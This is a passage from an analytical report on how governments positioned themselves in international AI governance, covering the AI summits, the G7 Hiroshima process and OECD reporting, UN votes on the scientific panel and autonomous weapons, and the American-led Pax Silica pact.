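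The wording was weak well before that. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text and was already labelled "revised" on its cover page. The Paris text also hardly changed in its last days. Governments may have objected to stronger wording earlier, or the hosts may have guessed what governments would refuse and left it out. Comparing only the late drafts with the final text cannot reveal either, nor can it show whether India diluted its text to win signatures or had no interest in catastrophic risk.

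A signature on a diluted text reveals little about the government that signs it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of governments that fear a catastrophe would sign a weak text, as would 90% of those that do not. An observer begins by thinking a particular government equally likely to belong to either group. If it signs, the probability that it fears a catastrophe becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51,

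which is barely higher than before. If a demanding text would attract 80% of the fearful governments and 20% of the others, a signature would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8.

Refusing a weak text is rarer, so it can be more informative. With the first set of figures, a refusal would lower the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or about 0.33. But that assumes fearful governments are less likely to refuse. If some refuse weak texts in protest, as Britain said it had, a refusal could raise the probability instead. The analyst therefore has to record the stated reason for each refusal.

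The table gives the positions of the comparison set. "Not listed" means that the government's name does not appear in the text, whether or not it was invited to sign.

| Government | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Signed both texts | Declined | Signed; rejected global governance |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Taiwan | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
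| South Korea | Signed | Signed both texts (host) | Signed | Signed |
| Japan | Signed | Signed both texts | Signed | Signed |
| Netherlands | Signed | Signed ministers' text | Signed | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed (host) | Signed both texts (co-chair) | Declined | Signed |
| France | Signed | Signed both texts | Signed (host) | Signed |
| India | Signed | Signed ministers' text | Signed (co-chair) | Signed (host) |
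| United Arab Emirates | Signed | Signed ministers' text | Signed | Signed |
| Singapore | Signed | Signed both texts | Signed | Signed |
| Canada | Signed | Signed both texts | Signed | Signed |
| Brazil | Signed | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
| Indonesia | Signed | Signed ministers' text | Signed | Signed |
| Kazakhstan | Not listed | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | Signed ministers' text | Signed | Signed |

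Excluding Taiwan, the other fifteen governments signed on 54 of 60 possible occasions, counting a signature on either Seoul text. Predicting a signature every time, with no information about chips or beliefs, would therefore have been right 90% of the time. Ten governments signed at every summit, and their holdings range from the Dutch lithography monopoly to Kenya's zeros in every category.

The summit record can test the two explanations only where governments differed, mainly at Seoul and in Paris. Seoul deserves more weight than Paris because its ministers' statement was the only one of the four texts that pointed towards a limit on frontier labs. The New Delhi signatures deserve almost no weight. Kratsios's speech there is better evidence of the US position than the US signature is.

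## Positions in the G7 Hiroshima process and the OECD

Because the G7 and the OECD work by consensus, they leave less evidence of disagreement than the summits do. Analysts have to infer countries' positions from changes in the wording, from which countries' companies take part, and from what leaders omit.

### What the agreements ask of developers

The OECD AI Principles, which form the core of the 2019 Recommendation, are the oldest and most general of these agreements. Under them, everyone who develops or operates AI should make it transparent, secure and safe, and be accountable for how it works. The 2024 revision added the clause on overriding or shutting down dangerous systems. A developer that ignores the Principles faces no penalty from the OECD, which reviews only what governments have done.

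In October 2023, the G7 leaders built on the OECD AI Principles with eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that expands these into eleven actions. The G7 asks developers of the most advanced systems to have outsiders test them, publish their limitations, share information about incidents and guard the models against theft. The risks listed in the code include biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models "making copies of themselves". Developers can ignore the code without penalty, and each jurisdiction can implement the actions in its own way, so a government could turn them into law or do nothing.

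The reporting framework adds some publicity. According to the UK government (2024), G7 members asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025. Organisations answer questions based on the eleven actions. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them, and companies that submit none are not listed.

The Friends Group makes no direct requests of developers. It has grown by about a third since its launch, when it had 49 members, according to Newsday.

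### Changes in the wording

The G7 drew up the guiding principles before the code, and the wording changed in between. In the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, transparency about training data "should also be supported", but in the code it is only something that appropriate measures "could include". The principles also reject systems that "enable criminal misuse", while the code rejects those that "promote" it, which is a narrower category because a general-purpose model can enable fraud without promoting it.

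Both changes suit companies that train large models, as the cost version would predict. But the code also added the list of catastrophic risks, which the principles lack, so the governments described the danger more precisely while asking for a little less on data. We can't tell from the final texts which governments wanted either change.

The 2023 Hiroshima process texts aimed at "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. By the Kananaskis summit in Canada, the G7 (2025) had replaced this with "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", and its digital ministers used the new phrase again in May 2026. Japan probably did not ask for the change. It led the March 2026 discussions of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose action plan kept the original wording.

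The United States and Britain are more likely to have objected to the word "safety". Tech Policy Press notes that both had removed it from the names of their AI safety institutes. But the UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), a notice introducing the ministers' text, lists "AI safety" as a commitment where the text itself has "Promoting Secure AI". This suggests that Britain had no great objection to the word and that the United States is the more likely objector, though a web editor may have chosen the notice's wording.

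Trump's presidency does not easily explain the change, because he was in office for both the 2018 G7 summit in Charlevoix and the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, both hosted by Canada. The G7 Research Group, which tracks leaders' commitments, counted 24 on AI at Charlevoix, 21 of which dealt with risks. It counted 47 at Kananaskis, where the emphasis had moved away from risk. American AI companies grew enormously between the two summits, so the shift fits the cost version of the argument. The comparison is loose, however, because the risks that worried leaders in 2018, when a third of the AI commitments promoted gender equality, were not those of today's frontier models.

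Small details can also reveal disagreement. In their May 2026 declaration, the G7 (2026) ministers "support" principles on protecting children but only "note" French work on the digital sector's use of resources. The published passage on energy contains two stray closing brackets. Negotiators put unsettled wording in square brackets, so these may be left over from a late argument, which would fit the reported American dislike of environmental language in Paris. The passage on AI risks has no stray brackets, which could mean that nobody objected to it or that proofreading removed them.

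### Which companies file reports

The OECD's list shows where the reporting organisations are based. The later column covers reports published from October to the end of November 2026.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in late 2026 | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 | No |
| Japan | 9 | 8 | No |
| United States | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | No |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | No |
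| Germany | 2 | 1 | No |
| India | 1 | 1 | No |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | American-owned |
| Italy | 0 | 0 | No |
| China | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Denmark, Israel, Luxembourg, Romania | 3 | 2 | No |
| Total | 25 | 35 | |

France and Japan, neither of which has a frontier lab, account for just over half of the 2026 reports, and the United States for a fifth. The French total rose from zero to ten in the year France held the G7 presidency, so the count seems to reflect a government's efforts to get organisations to report more than where companies build advanced AI. The French organisations include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and one of the two Korean reports came from a preparatory school. Mistral, the leading French developer, had promised a report in May, but its report was not listed by the end of November.

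OpenAI and Anthropic filed reports in both the 2025 and 2026 rounds. The list of reports leaves one American company's name blank in each round. The unnamed company in 2025 was Google, which CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* includes among the first companies to report, and it was probably Google again in 2026. The list has no report under the name of Meta or xAI.

American labs kept reporting after their government had turned against global governance of AI, so a company's report is poor evidence of its government's position. Their voluntary reporting does suggest that the burden is small, in which case concern about costs to American companies would give Washington little reason to oppose the framework.

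### What the leaders left out at Évian

The OECD launched a second version of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. The new version simplifies the questions for small companies, separates those for model developers from those for companies that only use models, and covers AI agents (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations pledged to file reports. The G7's digital ministers commended the new version on 29 May.

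Less than three weeks later, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations. None mentioned the Hiroshima process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). At Kananaskis a year earlier, the leaders had cited it in an annex on helping small firms adopt AI.

The leaders remained interested in frontier AI. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss its risks and opportunities, and a group of cyber experts to share information about it. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), they also agreed on common standards for assessing AI models. On 17 June they had lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei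 of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic on national-security grounds to suspend two frontier models, and Anthropic had shut them down worldwide.

At the lunch, governments and companies discussed a forum in which democracies would set AI safety standards under American leadership, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The forum might compete with the Hiroshima process. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that such standards would help ensure "continued access to the frontier models". Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, according to an OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*.

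The leverage version predicts something close to this, since Lehane described a forum whose members would keep access to American models. That could explain why a government that rejected global governance in New Delhi in February was discussing leading a standards effort in June. The belief explanation has some support too, since Trump said after the lunch that AI "could be bad" and that "we have to be careful". But by September he was mocking people who warned that it might kill everyone. Most of the detail about the forum comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in who sets the standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) notes that the companies proposed sharing oversight responsibilities with governments.

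The other members behaved much as the dependence version predicts for the short term. The European Union avoided quarreling over the suspended models and asked for closer cooperation, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). But Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warned that American companies could become "unassailable" abroad by owning and enforcing the standards. Bitter observes that G7 governments are also paying for alternatives to American technology, which should weaken the prediction over time.

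The forum was still undecided in the autumn. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had spoken to other governments about creating a safety organisation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the chair's statement on frontier AI included a high-level expert group as one option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). A chair can issue such a statement without every member's agreement, so it is weaker evidence of a common position than the declaration in May.

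The leaders may have dropped the Hiroshima process because the United States preferred a forum it would lead, or because the ministers had already dealt with the subject. Either way, the omission was a setback for Japan, which had promoted the process for three years.

### Why Japan sponsors the process

The code put little burden on Japanese industry, which explains why Japan would not object to it but not why Japan wanted to sponsor it. The code does not restrict the chip-making equipment and materials that Japan sells, and its heaviest demands apply to frontier labs, which Japan lacks. Some Japanese companies, including NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, did take on the work of reporting.

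There is little evidence that belief in catastrophic risk explains Japan's position. When Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Friends Group in 2024, he named disinformation as the danger, which would score below 1 on the belief scale. A year earlier, Dawn had described Japan as more accommodating towards AI than its G7 partners. Japan's AI budget also favoured innovation over safety. Of the 196.9 billion yen budgeted for 2025, 178 billion, about 90%, went to accelerating innovation, and safety and international cooperation shared the rest, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*.

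A Japanese wish to bridge American and European rules fits the 2023 texts better. The EU was then writing a binding AI law, while Japan and the United States preferred a more hands-off approach (Foo, 2023, Reuters). Both sides could accept a voluntary code that each jurisdiction implemented in its own way. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented the code as a complement to the coming EU law, and the United States could support it without passing a law of its own. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) also treats the code as a step towards a common framework. Japan may have had a commercial motive too, since its companies sell in both markets and would save money if they could follow one set of practices.

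The aim of bringing American and European rules closer together explains less of what Japan has done since. At the ministers' meeting in May 2026, Japan's representative, Noriko Horiuchi, asked for more developing countries in the Friends Group and more small companies in the reporting framework, according to the *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). These changes would enlarge a process that Japan leads without bringing the two sets of rules closer together. Kishida had pledged in 2024 that Japan would take the lead in forming global rules (Nordot, 2024). A host usually wants a long list of supporters, but that motive should have faded once the presidency passed to Italy after 2023. Japan has kept recruiting under three later presidencies, so it seems to want lasting influence over the rules as well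 as the prestige of a successful summit.

### The countries outside the G7

Agreement within the G7 cannot show that compute holdings have no effect on a country's position, because the group leaves out the governments that would best test this. China, second to the United States in compute, is not a member, and neither are most states with little compute.

Five of the sixteen governments in the comparison set belong to the G7: the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Canada. All five score 2 or 3 for compute on their territory, so the access version, which concerns states with hardly any compute, cannot be tested on them. They are also all wealthy democracies, and the other four are allies of the United States. When all five back the same text, any of these shared traits predicts that result equally well.

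The Friends Group covers a wider range of countries, but its members volunteered, as did the non-OECD states that adhere to the OECD Principles. A government that dislikes the Hiroshima process or the Principles can stay out, and its absence looks the same as indifference.

Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the G7 discussions at Évian as guests. Kenya and South Korea supported the leaders' statement on growth, which includes a paragraph on frontier AI, but Brazil and India are not named as supporters. The split does not follow the countries' places in the compute supply chain, since the supporters include both Kenya, which has no recorded compute, and South Korea, which has a great deal to sell. However, the statement is mostly about trade and economic imbalances, so AI probably did not cause the split.

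## Positions at the United Nations

Almost all the governments outside the G7 belong to the United Nations, including China and most of the states with no AI chips. But until February 2026 the General Assembly took its main decisions on civilian AI without a vote, so there is little record of individual countries' positions.

### Agreement without a vote

The Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The United States sponsored the March resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China sponsored the July resolution, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. China's choice of subject matches its diplomats' speeches, in which passages on AI touch on development three times as often as on security. Neither resolution was binding, so both main explanations predict the consensus.

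CSIS reports that in September 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel on AI, similar to those on climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

The text was a compromise between many Western governments, which wanted a panel of independent experts chosen on merit, and many developing countries, which stressed the right of states to shape the panel. Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. He said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its demand for capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark's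 delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

The choice of experts matters to the belief explanation because, if Haas is right about their influence, whoever picks them can affect what governments come to want. The panel also gives governments with no frontier lab a source of evidence other than foreign companies. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing". States with small compute holdings therefore had a practical reason to want the panel, whether or not they feared advanced AI.

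Joining a consensus can be weak evidence of support. At the same August meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. American diplomats were therefore willing to force a vote, but they let the AI resolution pass without one, and within a month their government was attacking what the resolution had created.

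### Washington and Beijing at the Security Council

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He wanted American AI to become the world's benchmark, and he offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. CSIS found no other government that objected in this way. The United States did not attend the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

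China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for rules made by international consensus. He also condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls.

The leverage version predicts Kratsios's speech, and a government whose supplies another country has cut off has reason to want the international rules that Ma called for. But the belief explanation also predicts both speeches, since Kratsios dismissed existential risk in his and Chinese officials had acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. Countries' responses to a clause guaranteeing everyone a supply of all the inputs to AI would be a better test of the leverage version, because the clause would also cover gallium and rare earths, whose supply China dominates.

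### The vote on the panel's members

On 12 February 2026, the Assembly voted on a list of 40 names that Guterres had recommended. An independent review had selected them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

The American representative asked for the vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition". With that last phrase she came close to admitting a material stake, though her main objection was to the UN's authority.

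Mexico and Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain wanted the experts to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, saying that this person managed a leading Russian state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The United Nations summary of the debate includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

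| Government | Vote | What it said or joined |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The UN is exceeding its mandate |
| China | In favour | The panel should give priority to capacity-building |
| United Kingdom | In favour, as a US ally | The panel should publish its working rules |
| France, Netherlands, Canada, South Korea | In favour, as US allies | Joint statement welcoming the panel and stressing its independence |
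| Japan | Probably in favour, as a US ally | Nothing reported |
| India, United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya | In favour or did not vote | Group of 77 statement regretting the vote |
| Kazakhstan | In favour or did not vote | Nothing reported |
| Taiwan | No seat | |

The entries for US allies rely on WTOP, which reports that America's allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Joint statements are weaker evidence of how a government voted. Ukraine joined the statement welcoming the panel but abstained, and Paraguay belongs to the Group of 77.

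The allies' votes are evidence against the idea that dependence on American chips leads countries to side with Washington. The Netherlands and South Korea control chokepoints in the supply chain, but they also buy American chips, as do Britain, France and Canada. All five voted with China on a question that Washington had chosen to contest. Even Britain, which made the same choice as the United States at all four AI summits, voted differently from it here. The allies may have felt free to do so because the vote mattered little to Washington, and there is no sign that it threatened anyone's supply of chips.

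In other respects the vote does little to test the two explanations, because both predict that nearly every state would vote yes. The panel reviews existing research and can't restrict a lab or a chip sale, so the cost explanation gives governments little reason to oppose it. A government that thinks the danger is slight also loses little if forty experts write a report about it. Of the 121 states that voted, 97% voted yes.

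Fifteen of the sixteen governments have a seat, and only the United States voted no. It differs from the others in too many ways to tell which one explains its vote. It has the most compute, owns the most chips and is the only government coded as rejecting the danger. Even if an analyst had used one of these traits to predict the vote in advance, the result would not have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because a single "no" assigned at random among the fifteen would match the prediction one time in fifteen, or about 7% of the time.

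### States that did not vote, and Taiwan

The panel had the support of 61% of UN members if the 72 states that did not vote are counted as withholding support, and 98% if they are all counted as supporters. Other recorded votes suggest how to count these states.

| Subject and date | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
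| Commonwealth of Independent States, 26 August 2025 | 114 | 1 | 19 | 59 |
| Autonomous weapons, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Members of the AI panel, 12 February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |

Many governments also missed the August vote, which had nothing to do with AI. Most delegations were present for the December votes, when the Assembly was working through its disarmament resolutions. So the 72 missing votes in February probably reflect low attendance more than a wish to avoid the subject, although a few governments may have stayed away so as not to annoy Washington.

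Governments voted twice on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which gives a rough idea of how absent states would have voted. In November, 156 states voted for it in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, with 5 against and 8 abstaining, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In December, eight more states voted and the "yes" total rose by eight, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Some governments may have changed their votes in between, but the totals suggest that most of the absent states supported the resolution.

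That pattern comes from a different subject, so an analyst should record a missing vote as missing, not as a "yes" or an abstention, and then look for an innocent explanation. The state may have been too far behind on its UN contributions to vote, as Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had been until shortly before the February meeting. It may also have missed other votes that week. The Assembly made its other appointments that afternoon without a vote, so they don't show which delegations were present.

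Taiwan had no vote, so its entry should be "not applicable" and should not count in any percentage. Leaving it out removes one of only four governments in the comparison set with the top score for chokepoints, which makes UN votes a poor test of the leverage version. Statements from Taipei could show what its government would have preferred, but that preference does not count as a position because the government never had to defend it in a negotiation.

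### Capacity before safety in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In the six months before it, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners sent more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most of the other groups put safety first.

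This ranking is weaker support for the access version than it appears, because of how the question was set up. The form, reproduced in the Global Digital Justice Forum's submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), listed seven themes, including capacity-building and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Respondents could choose up to four as priorities for urgent action, so the ranking probably reflects how many respondents picked each theme. If 90 of 100 governments had picked capacity-building and 85 had picked safety (invented figures), capacity-building would come first even though most governments had picked both.

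The published ranking also doesn't separate governments with chips from those without. In the later cloud census, only 24 countries had chips suited to training AI models, so at least 160 UN members had none available from the companies it covered. Even if all 24 had put safety first, the others could easily have outnumbered them.

The United Nations has posted the individual submissions on its website, so an analyst could sort the answers by each government's score for compute on its territory. The access version predicts that governments with a score of 0 will pick capacity-building more often than others. A government gives up nothing by picking it, so the number of these governments that left safety out when they had four choices would be more revealing.

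Governments' statements at the meeting show a similar interest in access. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) identifies universal access to AI technology as the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments. Governments were more divided on human rights. The statements by the EU, Australia and Uruguay mention international human rights law, while those by Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 do not mention human rights. This division doesn't follow the supply chain, because Japan, which has a part in chip-making, left out human rights, as did dozens of countries that make no chips.

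China's representative, Jia Guide, spoke on "Bridging AI Divides". He described digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", as 闫 (2026) reports in *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*. That principle would please governments that want chips from both great powers and would also help Chinese companies sell to American customers' allies and suppliers. The United States took part despite its vote in February, sending a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, called for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

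The scientific panel presented its preliminary report at the start of the meeting. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Governments that accepted the findings could therefore still disagree about which policies to adopt.

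There is little sign that the report moved governments towards agreement on frontier AI. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw governments and other participants converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None concerns loss of control or frontier models, although safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes. The list reflects the co-chairs' judgement rather than a vote.

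In his opening speech, Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and said he would soon propose a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. A recorded vote on the fund would test the material explanation better than the February vote did, because some governments would have to pay and others would receive support. If the Assembly voted on the fund and the baselines in separate resolutions, analysts could see whether states with little compute supported the baselines without being promised anything.

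In September 2026, Pakistan came close to saying that its support for limits on AI depended on access. It backed calls to pace the development of frontier AI but told the General Assembly that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. Pakistan is outside the comparison set, but the access version predicts this position. At the same session, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI.

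President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. South Korea sells memory chips and would gain from wider use of AI, although Lee presented the idea as a matter of fairness. South Korea will also co-chair the second Dialogue with Saint Kitts and Nevis in New York in May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the new co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas. South Korea's statements as co-chair, like those of a summit host, will be poor evidence of its own position.

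### Votes on autonomous weapons

The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, but since 2023 governments have also voted on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. These votes split the comparison set more than the panel did. In 2023 the First Committee approved a resolution asking the Secretary-General to gather views for a report on these weapons. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. India voted against it, as did Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger. China and the United Arab Emirates abstained, along with Israel, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and North Korea. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

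Three of the fifteen governments with a seat therefore withheld support, compared with one in February 2026, which means this vote could show much more. Three governments can be chosen from fifteen in 455 ways, so a trait that an analyst had named in advance, and that applied to exactly three governments, would have only a 1 in 455 chance of matching these three by luck.

No measure of supply chain holdings distinguishes the three countries that objected (China, India and the United Arab Emirates) from those that did not. China scores near the top on every measure, India had chips suited to training but no chokepoint, and the Emirates had no AI cloud region in October 2023. The United States had more compute than any of them and did not object, and neither did the Netherlands. Stated beliefs can't be used to distinguish the three either, because only China has a usable code.

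But this failure is only weak evidence against the material explanation in AI safety talks, because the stakes are different. A government's interest in autonomous weapons depends on its arms industry, its enemies and the wars it expects to fight. Several of the states that abstained in 2023 were in or near armed conflicts, and India and China have a disputed border. The weapons also don't need a large data centre, since a drone can run targeting software on a small onboard chip. A better measure of holdings for these votes would count drone factories and military spending.

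Positions on autonomous weapons also reflect a different belief, since a country can fear these weapons without fearing commercial models. Guterres called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and said international law must ban them, but he asked for far less on frontier models.

Comparisons between years need care because the resolution's request has changed. According to Stop Killer Robots, by 2025 the resolution asked states to complete the elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons, with a view to future negotiations. "No" votes in the full Assembly rose from three in 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024) to six in 2025, while abstentions fell from fifteen to seven. A government that switched from "yes" to "no" may have been reacting to the new wording.

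In the First Committee, delegations can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs of a resolution. This would be valuable in AI safety negotiations because paragraph votes show which clauses a government opposes, and summit declarations and G7 texts don't. In 2023, Russia announced that it would vote against four paragraphs of the weapons text as well as the whole resolution, according to the United Nations record. In 2025, delegations requested 160 votes on proposals or parts of them, according to the United Nations.

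Talks on the weapons themselves resumed in November 2026 and ended with an agreement to hold more talks. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The cost version predicts this resistance, and a binding rule was at least possible in these talks.

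## Joining the American and Chinese AI partnerships

Membership in the American-led Pax Silica or the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) does not reliably show which side a government is on. Pax Silica is a pact about supply chains, not safety, and Washington chooses its partners partly for what they can supply.

### Counting the members of Pax Silica

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The text covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to "frontier foundation models". In the Lithuanian government's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories promise to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to try to give "trusted partners" access to every layer of AI technology. They also see the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective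 policies" to protect sensitive technologies, so each government keeps its own export rules. The text's closest reference to AI safety is a remark that trustworthy systems are essential to security and prosperity. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed the declaration is not legally binding.

Reports from the second summit, in June 2026, differ on how many members Pax Silica had. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gave 22, and Brussels Report (2026) gave 24. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gave 35, but that is the number of governments that signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Bahrain signed that statement without having been admitted to Pax Silica, according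 to the same article.

The State Department's official list, published on 26 June, included ten new signatories, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Fourteen had signed before the summit, so the total was 24, counting the European Union as one. By August the total was 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts 24 countries and the EU, plus Taiwan, which endorsed the declaration separately and is not one of the 25.

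Members have received little so far. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department has also proposed up to $50 million for a system that would verify cargo passing through Panama and speed up trusted shipments. Governments that signed in the first year were therefore acting mostly on the expectation of future benefits.

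### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026. They were the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had joined in January and February. They agreed to treat protecting AI technologies and infrastructure as a shared responsibility, and proposed five working groups.

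The declaration broadly defines "sensitive technologies" to include components, raw materials and know-how, and "critical infrastructure" to include ports, energy systems and digital platforms, according to iFeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). But it has no common list of controlled technologies and does not legally oblige anyone to restrict exports to China.

According to iFeng, the Financial Times reported on 16 November that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign that week. Some EU members worried that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. There is no record that any of the four signed. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted only the United States and nine partners. The newspaper may have been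 describing the original ceremony, so the Dutch position is better described as "no recorded signature" than as a refusal.

Kazakhstan's absence is equally uninformative, because the governments that joined Pax Silica in June may not have been invited. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", and none of those governments signed there.

### The AI Opportunity statement as a position on regulation

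The June *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 governments signed, is the only one of these American-led texts that takes a position on how to regulate AI. In the Japanese foreign ministry's copy, the signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" that lets companies test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted" AI systems. They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and want to expand access to compute and perhaps export AI technology together. The text uses "innovation" eight times but never uses "risk" or "safety", and it names no catastrophic harm.

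Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, presented the statement as a choice, saying that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex likewise summarised it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement's wording is milder than either description. It does not rule out any kind of regulation, and a government could argue that mandatory safety tests promote growth by making customers trust AI. Its commitments are also weakly worded, since the signatories "aim", "seek", "plan" and "endeavor".

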